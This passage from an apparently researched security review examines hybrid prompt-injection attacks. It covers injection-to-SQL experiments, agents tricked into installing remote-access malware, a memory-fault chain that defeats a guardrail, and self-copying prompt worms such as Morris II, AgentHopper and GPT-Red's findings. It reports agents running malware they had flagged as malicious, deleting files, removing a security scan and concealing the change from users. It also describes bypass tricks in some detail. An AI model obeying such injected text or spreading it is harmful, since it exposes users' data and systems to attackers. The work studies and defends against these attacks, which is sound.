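These catalogues are now easier to use together. Invicti reports that an appendix to the 2026 language-model list maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATT&CK, ATLAS and CWE. In September, OWASP (2026) highlighted a "crosswalk" linking its AI guidance to established security and compliance frameworks. The separation argument therefore overstates the divide between the published frameworks in late 2026. But a cross-reference only shows that two kinds of attack are related. The shop still has to trace the path through its own system to learn that a stranger's email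 can reach its faulty lookup tool.

CWE describes kinds of weakness, whereas CVE numbers individual flaws in particular products. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the CWE entry for prompt injection in a public vulnerability database, places prompt injection under command injection, the family of weaknesses in which outside text becomes part of a command. The entry allows the weakness to be "primary" (existing by itself) or "resultant" (following from another weakness), so it can cover chains that begin with a classical exploit.

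Software makers use this category. A vulnerability record from GitLab, which runs a software development platform, cites it in a version that GCVE dates to 13 October 2026. The record lists prompt injection as the only weakness type, so that field does not show whether a second flaw was involved.

The output side is harder to trace. MITRE's *CWE-1426* describes poor validation of what a generative model produces, but MITRE discourages analysts from assigning it to real vulnerabilities. An analyst who finds a website running a script from a chatbot's answer will probably record it as cross-site scripting. Developers can identify the right repair from that label, but someone who searches the records for prompt injection could miss the case.

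This may affect how risky prompt injection appears. For the 2026 list, the OWASP team collected 7,714 incidents, mainly from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident numbers alone. It stayed in first place because a vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking.

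OWASP says the count is low because security teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. The low count could also mean that attackers rarely use the method, or that some attack chains that begin with an injection are recorded under the classical flaw that completed them. The ranking does not show how much each explanation contributes.

### Why prompt injection has no parameterised query

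The CWE entry places prompt injection under command injection, which encourages a comparison that David C calls dangerous. In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that security professionals who know SQL injection well may expect the same kind of fix to work for prompt injection, and design their systems accordingly.

A parameterised query has placeholders for values, and the program sends those values to the database separately from the command. David C compares this to a feature of some ARM processors, which tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the tags. In both cases, the database or processor itself keeps instructions and data apart.

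A prompt template can mark where untrusted text goes, but this doesn't separate instructions from data as reliably as a parameterised query does. David C describes a recruitment tool whose model scores each CV against a job's requirements. If a candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, the model may follow it even if the template marks where the CV goes. Respan reports that OWASP, in its 2026 entry, likewise finds no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

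David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns against any product whose seller promises to stop prompt injection, and advises developers to put more effort into fixed rules, enforced outside the model, that limit what the system can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

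One such rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, is that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. In the shop, an assistant reading a customer's email could then see only that customer's orders. The shop would have to enforce this through the database account's permissions, because an attacker could use the order number to rewrite the faulty query, including any limit written into it.

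David C also recommends logging the model's input, output and tool use. Attackers usually need several attempts to succeed, and failed tool calls can reveal the early ones. For a hybrid attack, such a log also shows the hostile email and the strange database query in one place.

Developers can completely fix the classical half of a hybrid attack, and experience with SQL injection suggests they should not wait. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but few of the websites that came to depend on databases were protected against it, and attacks peaked around 2010. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build generative AI into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

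Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison with SQL injection, for a different reason. They argue that it makes prompt injection sound too limited, since an injected prompt can use all the permissions of the application around the model, while SQL injection typically affects only the database. They see a closer resemblance to script injection, which also runs inside an application and can lead to remote code execution. However, SQL injection can sometimes lead to remote code execution too, so their contrast understates it.

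### The case for ordinary threat modelling

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that hybrid attacks don't need a new kind of threat model, because they combine two problems that security engineers already know how to handle. The first is the confused deputy, a privileged program that acts for an outsider. The standard response is to check whether the person behind a request has the right to make it. The second is unchecked output, which engineers handle by making the output safe for whichever program receives it.

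Ordinary threat modelling brings the two halves together. A team draws the parts of its system, marks each point where information passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and decides what to check there. If the team treats the language model as untrusted, it will check the model's output as well. The shop would then use a parameterised query for the order number, just as it would if a stranger had typed it, and the attack would fail even though the assistant followed the hidden instruction. *Trusting AI Output*, from the login software company Auth0, takes this approach. It describes cross-site scripting, SQL injection and remote code execution as old vulnerabilities that "are back", and advises developers to treat the model as an interpreter of untrusted user input.

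The two-question test strengthens this position, since a team that had fixed every classical weakness would face little risk from hybrid attacks, except those that use worms or command channels. The DeepSeek case is also consistent with it, because the missing step was an ordinary output check.

This is largely right about how to repair the flaws, but less convincing about whether a team will find them. Before the shop connected its assistant to incoming mail, only employees could use the lookup tool, and a reviewer could reasonably have rated the SQL flaw as minor. The connection made the flaw serious, even though the tool's code hadn't changed. Ordinary threat modelling would catch this if the team repeated it whenever an agent gained a new source of text or a new tool. The separation argument is most useful as a warning about teams that don't repeat their threat modelling after such changes.

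The confused deputy also has a remedy that is difficult to apply to a language model. A conventional program can track who made each request. An agent combines an employee's question, a customer's email and several documents, and the resulting tool call doesn't show which of them prompted it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says the risk can be reduced but not removed.

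Lowering the agent's privileges to those of the least trusted author avoids the difficulty but makes the agent less useful. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email could no longer look up another customer's order for an employee in the same session. If the shop keeps the broader privileges and repairs only the lookup tool, the attacker can still steal data without a hybrid attack, by asking for recent invoices by email. Checking the output for query syntax will not prevent this.

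Treating the model as untrusted also means relying on the software that contains it, and the main demonstration by Banerjee and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. A crash of the query-rephrasing component removes a protection against jailbreaks that the model's safety team may be counting on, but a reviewer concerned with reliability might rate the crash as minor because users still get their answers.

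## Laboratory experiments on chained attacks

People who debate threat models assume that attack chains work. Researchers can test this by building an application and attacking it repeatedly, changing one part at a time. They have done so for chains that end in a database or an infected computer, and have estimated the success rate of a chain that tampers with a computer's memory.

### SQL injection through prompts

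In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a job-listings website with a chatbot that answered visitors' questions from the site's database. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the LangChain toolkit, which placed each question in a template alongside a description of the database tables. The model wrote a query, LangChain ran it, and the model turned the result into an answer. One version could run a single query per question, while another could run several. In both, the chatbot's database account could read, change or delete anything, so the model was the only safeguard.

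The researchers tried many attacks, chose seven as examples and ran each one 30 times.

| Attack | Success, one-query chatbot | Success, multi-query chatbot | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Tighter database permissions |
| Change another user's phone number | 100% | 100% | Tighter database permissions |
| Copy out the table of users | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting; preloaded data |
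| Delete a table despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Tighter database permissions |
| Read another user's data despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting; preloaded data |
| Plant text in a job listing that makes the chatbot deny there are any jobs | 100% | 60% | Guard model |
| Plant text in a job listing that changes a user's email address | Not possible | 100% | Tighter database permissions; guard model |

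LangChain's standard template contained no rule against deleting, changing or copying data, so the model wrote whatever query the visitor asked for. The researchers then added a rule against changing data. Telling the model to ignore the rule failed, but they got past it with text that imitated the template's layout, recorded the forbidden deletion as already done and then repeated the request, because the model continued the pattern. To get around a rule against reading other people's data, the researchers only had to claim to be the other person.

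The job-listing attacks are indirect prompt injections. In the email attack, an innocent visitor asks about job descriptions, and the chatbot retrieves the planted listing. The chatbot changes the victim's email address, then answers the visitor's question without mentioning the listing. The attacker could then take over the victim's account through a password reset. A read-only database account would have stopped this attack, so it passes the two-question test if loose database permissions count as a classical weakness.

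The researchers picked examples that already worked, so the 100% success rate means only that finished attacks kept working, and another attacker's first attempt might still fail.

They also tried the attacks on six other models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, and had to rewrite most of the prompts to suit them. Two of the open models made too many mistakes to run the multi-query chatbot. On the five reliable models, including GPT-3.5, every attack worked except the one on the email address. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but mentioned it in their answers or got stuck repeating the change. GPT-4 did not carry out the email attack in 2023, though the team later got it to work.

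The team tested its four defences on an online bookshop with about two million reviews. Tighter permissions made the chatbot's account read-only. Query rewriting limited each query to the current user's records, and preloading put those records in the prompt so that the model didn't need to query for them. The fourth defence, a guard, was a second language model that checked query results for injected text before the chatbot's model read them. Together the defences stopped all seven attacks, but no single one did. For example, a read-only account can still be used to read other people's records, and injected text might mislead the guard too.

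### Tests on real applications and newer models

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, then tested attacks on five open-source applications installed on their own machines. They hired two security analysts and gave each up to three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack type that the team considered applicable. A language model that the team had trained to write attack prompts succeeded in 11, nine of them against GPT-3.5.

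The count of 23 excludes four combinations that the applications' design made impossible. Dataherald's code rejected any query that would change data. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so a planted instruction could not trigger a second. Counting these four as failed attacks gives 22 successes in 27 combinations. The exclusions may be the study's most useful result for developers, because ordinary code reliably blocked attacks that instructions to the model did not.

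An improved guard model caught 99.55% of 1,120 planted prompts and missed about five. The result is encouraging, but analysts wrote the original prompts to fool a chatbot without a guard, and many of the 1,120 were machine-generated variations on those originals. An attacker who knew about the guard would write prompts to fool both the guard and the chatbot.

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tried similar techniques on more recent models and had no success. Simply telling a model to ignore earlier instructions no longer worked reliably. However, they didn't refine their prompts, whereas the 2023 team had adapted its prompts to each model. An attacker willing to write new prompts might therefore still succeed.

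There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that public reports of customer databases destroyed in this way are rare, and suggest that this is because disclosure is limited and such systems are new. They point instead to flaws listed in public vulnerability records, including cases where toolkits ran model-written queries with little filtering.

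### Do these attacks defeat parameterised queries?

None of the seven attacks in the 2023 experiments had to get past a parameterised query, because the model wrote the entire query each time. McHugh and colleagues, who cite these experiments in their discussion, nevertheless write that SQL attacks made through prompts bypass parameterised queries.

The claim is correct for that kind of chatbot, because there is no fixed command to protect. Pedro and colleagues rejected conventional tools for cleaning SQL input for the same reason.

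The claim is wrong for a tool like the one in the shop example, where the model supplies only an order number. If the repaired tool receives query syntax, the database looks for an order with that string as its number and finds none. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian likewise consider parameterized queries necessary when a program inserts values, but insufficient when the model writes the query's structure.

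Pedro and colleagues, whose work McHugh and colleagues cite, begin their 2025 advice to developers by suggesting parameterised queries as a replacement for SQL written by the model. None of these studies compared the two designs on the same prompts, so the conclusion is based on how databases handle parameters, which is well understood and doesn't depend on which model supplies the value.

Parameterised queries leave one gap, because they don't check who is asking. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public report of a shopping chatbot that gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses to anyone who supplied an order number. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an outsider could guess them. Each was a valid value, so a parameterised query would have accepted it. The shop's repaired lookup tool would have the same problem unless it also checked that the order belonged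 to the person who sent the email.

### Getting agents to install malware

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether agents would install malware on the computers they ran on. The figures here come from the 18-model version of the paper, which dates its tests to July 2025.

Each hostile prompt contained an encoded program, instructions for decoding and running it, and a message pressing the model to comply. The program was a widely used remote-access tool that connects back to the attacker and waits for commands, a classical form of command and control. The researchers used one virtual machine for the victim and another for the attacker. They counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's machine received the connection, even if the model had agreed to help.

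| Route | What happened | Models that installed the malware |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The attacker typed the prompt to an agent that could run commands | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned document store | An innocent user asked a question, and the agent retrieved a document with the prompt hidden in tiny white text | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Fellow agent | One agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent that could run it | 18 of 18 (100%) |

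Five of the models compromised by direct injection had identified the prompt as malicious but ran the program anyway. In the attacks through documents and other agents, the user still got a correct answer to the original question and saw nothing in the conversation that would have revealed the attack.

These percentages are the share of models labelled vulnerable. The researchers ran each of six prompts up to three times and labelled a model vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. A model therefore gets the same label whether one attempt in 18 succeeded or all of them did. The results for individual prompts suggest that isolated successes don't explain most of the total. The most effective prompt delivered through the document store had a success rate of 77.8%, and one delivered through another agent reached 100%, although these figures may also count a prompt as successful if any of its runs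 succeeded.

The document-store result also depends on the agent retrieving the hostile text. The researchers put that text in the same passage as harmless content to make retrieval more likely, because they wanted to test the model rather than the search. In a large collection, an attacker would also have to get the passage into the search results.

Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the 100% figure to trust between agents. Some models that had refused the command when it came from a person or a document ran it when another agent sent it. But the experiment also made carrying out the first agent's instructions the second agent's whole job, and it removed the pushy message around the command. Either change could have made a refusal less likely. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the second agent the same command and the same job, but telling it that a person had sent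 the command.

The researchers also tested a much narrower tool, because an agent with unrestricted access to a command line is arguably dangerous whatever the model does. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool that was only supposed to check whether another computer was reachable. It took a network address, but it also ran any command attached to the address. All three models passed on an address with the malware command attached, both under direct injection and after reading a poisoned document. The attack through a fellow agent failed because the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest.

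The researchers then switched to a file-search program with an option for running other programs, and the attack worked on all three models, even when it came through another agent. These narrower tests are clearer examples of hybrid attacks than the main experiment. A developer could fix the network tool by making it accept only valid addresses, and the search tool by removing the dangerous option. Neither fix would make the model harder to mislead.

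The agents had little other protection. Their standing instructions told them to work securely but gave no detailed security rules, and the researchers left out the more elaborate prompt defences that a developer might add. This was a reasonable way to test what the models would refuse by themselves, but it makes the results a poor guide to the security of a product that isolates its agent from the rest of the computer or asks a person to approve each command.

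### Cascade's calculated success rate

Banerjee and colleagues attack a better-defended target in the main demonstration of Cascade. The attacker crashes the component that rephrases queries, corrupts the guardrail's copy of the query and sends a jailbreak to the main model. The researchers give a success rate for a chain that crosses software, hardware and a model, which makes the demonstration useful here even though it is not a hybrid prompt injection attack.

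The memory fault is a flipped bit, a 0 that becomes a 1 or the reverse. A program on the same physical machine can cause one by accessing neighbouring memory cells very rapidly, a technique called Rowhammer. The researchers considered three places to flip a bit. The attacker could change a word that triggers the guardrail, such as "bomb", into a harmless one. The attacker could also alter the setting that controls how much weight the guardrail gives the trigger word, so that the guardrail ignores it. The third option was to give a random word so much weight that it outweighs the rest of the query.

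| Effect of the memory fault | Fault occurs | Guardrail misled | Jailbreak works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word changed | 0.973 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.654 |
| Trigger word ignored | 0.973 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.574 |
| Random word given too much weight | 0.973 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.750 |

Changing the trigger word gives 0.973 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.654. Giving a random word too much weight works best, at 0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 = 0.750. It is also easier, because the attacker doesn't need to know where the trigger word is.

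The researchers calculated these end-to-end rates rather than measuring them over many runs of the complete chain. They took the 0.973 from an earlier paper on memory faults. A second paper gives 0.993, which would raise the best result to 0.765. The researchers used 50 malicious prompts from a public benchmark to measure how often a changed query misled the guardrail.

The jailbreaks were odd-looking strings of text added to the prompts. Searching for them required access to a model's internal parameters and took about two hours per prompt on four graphics processors. The search succeeded for 41 prompts, which the paper gives as 82% in its table and 80% in its text. With the lower figure, the best result falls to 0.73. The models were small, open ones from Meta's Llama family. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier findings that such strings can transfer to commercial models, but their own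 rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a prompt that gets past the guardrail is no more or less likely than any other to jailbreak the main model. This may be wrong, because a bluntly worded request could be less likely to succeed at both steps. If both tests used the same 50 prompts, the counts limit how much this could change the result. For the changed trigger word, 41 prompts got past the guardrail and 41 jailbroke the main model, so between 32 and 41 did both. That gives an overall rate between 0.62 and 0.80. For the random word, the range is only 0.74 to 0.80.

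The steps missing from the product matter more. It has no factor for getting a program onto the same physical machine as the guardrail or for crashing the rephrasing component, which amounts to assuming that both always succeed. If the crash worked half the time, the best rate would drop from 0.75 to 0.375. The researchers give no success rate for any of the flaws that could cause the crash.

Among the steps with a numerical success rate, the memory fault limits the attack least. Making it completely reliable would raise the chain's best overall success rate only from 0.750 to 0.771. The jailbreak is the least reliable of these steps in that version of the chain, and halving its success rate would halve the overall rate.

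In a separate test without any tampering, the guardrail blocked 63% of the harmful queries that the main model had failed to stop. Some attackers would get through without a memory fault, so the calculated rate doesn't show how many of the successes depended on the fault.

### The same flaw with different models

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket website, for testing, and it provides the best evidence on how much a chained attack depends on its model. The site's assistant ran on the site's own server and could fetch any web address, so an outsider could use it to open administrator pages that accepted requests only from that server. This attack, a server-side request forgery, works only if the model makes the request and the application doesn't check the address.

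The researchers tested seven models in April 2026, trying each attack ten times on each model. Llama 3.3 carried out every direct attack on every attempt, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none. Results for other models varied by attack. GPT-oss 120B deleted a user's account in all ten attempts but never revealed the user records. Gemini 3 Pro Preview deleted the account every time and revealed the records seven times, but never checked for services running on the server. A single success rate for "request forgery through a chatbot" would mean very little, because success varied this much by model and attack even though the application had the same flaw throughout.

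A stricter prompt with a list of permitted addresses stopped all the direct attacks. The researchers then planted a review on the site claiming that the list now included an administrators' page. With the original prompt, this indirect attack had succeeded five times in ten on GPT-oss and six times in ten on Llama 3.3. With the stricter prompt, it never succeeded on GPT-oss but succeeded every time on Llama 3.3. The rise on Llama 3.3 may be partly chance, given so few attempts, but the list clearly failed to protect that model. A developer could instead enforce the list in the application's code, where a planted review could not change it.

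Experiments like these can show that a chain is possible and identify the step where it most often fails. They can't measure how often it would work against current products, which may use newer models, narrower permissions and checks that the test applications lack. The zero success rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also don't prove that those models were safe. Even if attempts are independent, an attack that works one time in four will fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. These attempts weren't independent, because the researchers ran all ten in one conversation, and Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the same prompt was repeated. The researchers also didn't try to improve prompts that failed, which a determined attacker would do.

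## Experiments on prompts that copy themselves

Once started, a worm spreads from each victim to the next without further action by the attacker, whereas the laboratory attacks on databases and virtual machines mostly stopped at the system they reached. Since 2024, several research teams have tested whether hostile text can spread like a worm among agents that read one another's mail, files or code.

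### What a worm needs

A worm needs a carrier that brings it to a new machine, a way to run there, a way to copy itself, and a route to the next machine. Older worms ran because of either a software flaw or a person's mistake. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) contrast the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000, which ran when people clicked on an email attachment, with the Morris worm of 1988, which needed no click.

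A self-copying prompt can travel between agents in an email, a document or a code comment. It takes effect when a model reads and follows it, and it copies itself when the model repeats it in something the agent writes. It spreads through connections that the agent already uses for its work. For example, if the shop's mail assistant writes to a supplier and the supplier's own assistant reads the message, hostile text could pass from one company to the other without anyone opening an attachment.

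The model copies the prompt, but delivery of the copy depends on the application around the model. Cohen and colleagues distinguish passive from active delivery. In passive delivery, the text stays in a store of old messages until a later task retrieves it. In active delivery, the model's output determines what the application does next, such as forwarding a message, so each infection immediately triggers another.

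### Morris II and the email assistants

Cohen and colleagues named their worm Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm. They wrote an email assistant that stored incoming mail in a searchable collection and gave the model the most relevant old messages whenever it drafted a new email. The hostile email combined a jailbreak with instructions to repeat the whole text and add private information from the user's other emails. When the user sent the resulting draft, the recipient's assistant stored it and became the next host.

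The first version of the paper tested the idea on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA, using the researchers' own emails. A later version used Gemini 1.5 Flash and public emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers built mailboxes for 20 employees, each containing 100 real emails and the hostile one, and had the assistant write 3,000 drafts. When the model received 20 old emails as context, about 20% of replies and expanded drafts carried both the worm and some private data. Drafts written from a subject line alone carried both less often, because the search found the hostile email less often.

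Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new victim about once every five emails. They calculated this 20% rate by multiplying the average success rates of retrieval, copying and data theft, which assumes that the three are independent.

The small mailboxes are a bigger problem, because a context of 20 emails held a fifth of each mailbox. Even an email picked at random would have been included about one time in five. In a separate test, the search returned 70% of the mailbox. It included the hostile email 77.1% of the time when that email opened with a paragraph about Enron, but 19.5% of the time when it opened with general greetings. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, a context of 20 would cover 0.2%. For the worm to spread at the same rate there, its emails would have to resemble its victims' correspondence far more closely. An attacker could write a suitable opening for one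 company, but it would work less well once the worm reached people outside that company.

The researchers also tested whether the text survived repeated copying. They skipped the search, put the hostile email in the model's context, and passed each output to the next of the 20 employees. Copying and data theft succeeded together more than 90% of the time until the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on the amount of context. With ten emails as context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. Only exact copies counted, so these figures may understate the danger from text that changes slightly but still works.

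The injected text influenced what the assistant wrote but not whom it wrote to, so the private details went to the user's usual correspondents rather than to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing people.

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the email attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and reports that it still worked. Both the original experiment and this one used test applications. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, but notes that nobody observed it spreading on public email systems. The worm depends on an assistant that automatically stores, retrieves and processes strangers' messages.

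### Prompt Infection and cooperating agents

In Morris II, each host belonged to a different person. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied agents that worked together inside one application. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the others planned, summarised, edited and wrote. Only the first agent saw the hostile document, so the injected prompt had to reach the others through the agents' messages.

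Self-copying let the attacker combine the agents' permissions, so no single agent needed both to read personal records and to run code. In the data-theft experiment, the hostile text included a space for notes. An agent with access to personal records added them to the notes, and a later agent that could run code sent them to the attacker.

Lee and Tiwari tested the attack on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a simpler injection that asked the first agent to pass an order on once. When every agent could see the whole message history, self-copying usually worked better for scams, malicious links and manipulated content. The simpler injection worked better for data theft with more than three agents, probably because copying a long prompt interfered with each agent's part in the theft. When agents saw only part of the history, the simpler injection often failed to get past the second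 agent. Self-copying still worked, but its success rate was about 20% lower than with a shared history.

GPT-3.5 resisted infection better overall than GPT-4o, partly because it often took no action or copied the prompt incorrectly. GPT-4o was better at recognising hostile text but carried out the attack more accurately when it was fooled. Lee and Tiwari write that GPT-4o ignored 66% of the self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%. These figures come from a breakdown of failed attacks, so they are probably shares of the failures rather than of all attempts.

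A second experiment placed 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town, where they talked in random pairs. The researchers infected one agent at the start by replacing its standing instructions, which an outsider usually can't do. The infection reached every agent after 4.7 turns in a town of ten and after 6.3 turns in a town of twenty.

The infection spread only if the agents kept retrieving the hostile text from memory. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a model assigned. The hostile text normally scored 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns because memories with higher scores displaced the text. When the researchers added a request for a top score to the text, GPT-4o gave it 10 every time and the infection persisted. Calculating importance without having a model read the text would have prevented this particular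 trick.

### AgentHopper and the code repositories

In 2025, Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported flaws in AI coding assistants, including one in GitHub Copilot. For a few weeks, several popular assistants had flaws that let an injection run any program on a developer's computer. His post *AgentHopper* describes a worm he built to exploit four of them.

The chain starts when a developer's assistant reads hostile text in a code file. The text contains separate instructions for Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro, each set written to exploit that assistant's flaw. Three could change their own configuration and so give themselves more freedom to act. The fourth could misuse a file-search program, as in the experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues.

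The compromised assistant then downloads and starts AgentHopper, an ordinary program. AgentHopper searches the computer for code repositories, adds the hostile text to their files and uploads the changes. When another developer fetches the code and an assistant reads it, the process repeats.

AgentHopper is the clearest hybrid among these experiments because, at every hop, the model must follow the text in the altered file and the assistant must have a flaw that lets the text start the program. The makers of all four assistants have fixed the flaws, which stops the worm as Rehberger built it.

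An ordinary program also makes the copies, so the text doesn't change from one hop to the next as it did in Morris II, and defenders have a familiar kind of pattern to look for. Embrace The Red suggests that GitHub and companies selling malware detection could spot a widespread infection quickly. Developers can also put a passphrase on the keys they use to upload code and turn on branch protection, which limits who can change a project's main files and how. Both measures make it harder for the infection to spread, and neither relies on the model.

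AgentHopper was a demonstration with no measured success rate. Rehberger built in a safety switch that asked for approval before the program altered each repository. Brodt and colleagues found that worms covered more stages of their kill chain than any other category of attack. Two of the three worms reached five stages, but three cases are too few to support a general claim.

### Worms that settle in an agent's files

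By 2026, researchers were testing agents that keep notes and settings in files and read them at each start. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a worm that gets an agent to write hostile text into its start-up instructions. The agent loads this text in every new session, and the text has more authority there than it would in a web page or a message. The worm spreads through web pages, shared add-ons and messages between agents. Because a model may paraphrase a message when passing it on, the version that spreads by message includes a word-by-word check of the copy.

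*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines how worms spread between different agent platforms. It reports that a carrier's usefulness depends on where the application places the text in the model's input. It also finds that reading can be more dangerous than writing, contrary to the usual assumption about protecting data from tampering. Making files read-only gives limited protection because an agent that reads a hostile file may still follow the instructions in it.

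Another study, by researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, used a simulated coding task with six agents, according to thenote.app's *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files*. The researchers repeatedly varied hostile messages and kept the ones that spread best. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that this produced working messages for four unwanted actions, including deleting a user's files and running an installation script, on both models tested. None used advanced jailbreaks. Many argued that preserving information in files is valuable, which seemed to work on the models. The search selected for messages that survived two hops, far fewer than the 20 in Morris II.

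### OpenAI's automated attacker

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a post called "Self-replicating prompt injections exist" on 25 September 2026. The company had found the injections on 27 June with GPT-Red, a model it uses to attack its other models. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, and the company uses the results in training.

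According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report that quotes the post at length, OpenAI gave the attacker its usual kinds of goal and also told it to make the target repeat the injection somewhere public. The attacker was therefore deliberately searching for self-copying text.

In the simplest example, a user asked a language-model assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and arrange a session. The email contained a request, with a harmless-sounding reason, to reply in Spanish and quote the entire message. The model did both, so its reply contained the same request.

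Other injections did more damage. In one case, a user asked an agent to make a spreadsheet from a dataset that contained a fake system warning. The agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. In another, the injection imitated a note from earlier work, and the agent removed a security scan from a build script. OpenAI also found injections that copied themselves into code comments. A longer attack in the workplace chat service Slack led an agent through several messages until it wrote to people the attacker chose and reposted the injection.

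All of this happened with simulated tools, and OpenAI observed no effect outside them. Cross points out that the published examples show one agent copying the text, but no second agent reading it and copying it again. In the email and file examples, the attacker and target were both research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack example, both were GPT-5.5.

OpenAI said it published the findings because the type of attack was new, but Cohen and colleagues had built self-copying injections two years earlier. The new part is that an automated attacker found such injections while attacking a leading developer's own models, and some of them used much less conspicuous wording. Morris II relied on an elaborate role-play, whereas a request to quote an email looks like routine office work.

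OpenAI has added self-copying to the goals that GPT-Red pursues during training. Future models will therefore encounter self-copying injections before release, and the company expects those models to resist them better.

### Worms with no flaw to repair

The experiments meet the four needs of a worm in different ways, and only AgentHopper relies on a software flaw.

| Experiment | How the text runs | What makes the copy | Route to the next host | Software flaw needed? |
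|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II | The assistant retrieves an old email while drafting | The model | Outgoing email | No |
| Prompt Infection | An agent reads another agent's message | The model | Messages inside the application | No |
| AgentHopper | A coding assistant reads a file and starts a program | An ordinary program | Code repositories | Yes, one for each assistant |
| GPT-Red's email example | The assistant opens an email to answer it | The model | The reply | No |

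All four attacks fail if the model ignores the injected text. AgentHopper also fails once developers fix the assistants' flaws. The other three use no exploits, so developers have no such flaw to fix. They pass the two-question test only because they depend on copying themselves, as some malware does.

A security team can install four updates against AgentHopper, but no update exists for Morris II, because it spreads through the assistant's intended functions of storing mail, searching it and writing replies. The team has to restrict those functions or detect the worm as it spreads. It also has to remove the hostile text from every mailbox the worm has reached, since an assistant could retrieve a remaining copy months later.

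Copying is a more reliable sign of a worm than any particular wording. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that looks for similarities between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in their tests and falsely flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. OpenAI's email example would be a harder test, because people and mail programs often quote whole messages.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses its own language model to choose an attack for each machine it reaches. The researchers tested it in an isolated virtual network. The worm is not a hybrid because it involves no prompt injection. Repairing software flaws would slow it down, but training commercial models to resist injections would have no effect on it.

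### What limits the spread

A worm keeps growing only if each infected host infects more than one new host on average. Permissions affect this number most directly. If the shop's assistant had only the privileges of the person it was answering, a hostile email from one customer could never enter a reply to another, which would block Morris II's passive route.

In the published GPT-Red email example, the reply goes back to the sender, so the injected text would reach new victims only if other people were in the conversation or somebody forwarded it later.

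Human approval helps when the copied prompt looks strange. Morris II put its text in a separate section of the email, where anyone reading the draft would probably notice it. A quoted message at the bottom of a reply is much easier to miss. Approval also fails if the agent can turn it off, as some of AgentHopper's targets could, or if users disable it to save time.

Differences between models slow a worm but don't necessarily stop it. The same text survived 20 hops far better on one model than on another, and AgentHopper needed separate instructions for each product. But an attacker can include several sets of instructions in one text, and *Mind Viruses* reports messages that spread on both models it tested.

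Resistance to injection matters most when it is high enough that each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes through a six-agent system and reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% with four design changes. An infected agent would have to expose about three others to infect one at the first rate, and about 24 at the second. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red. At that rate, an infected agent would have to expose about 27 others to infect one.

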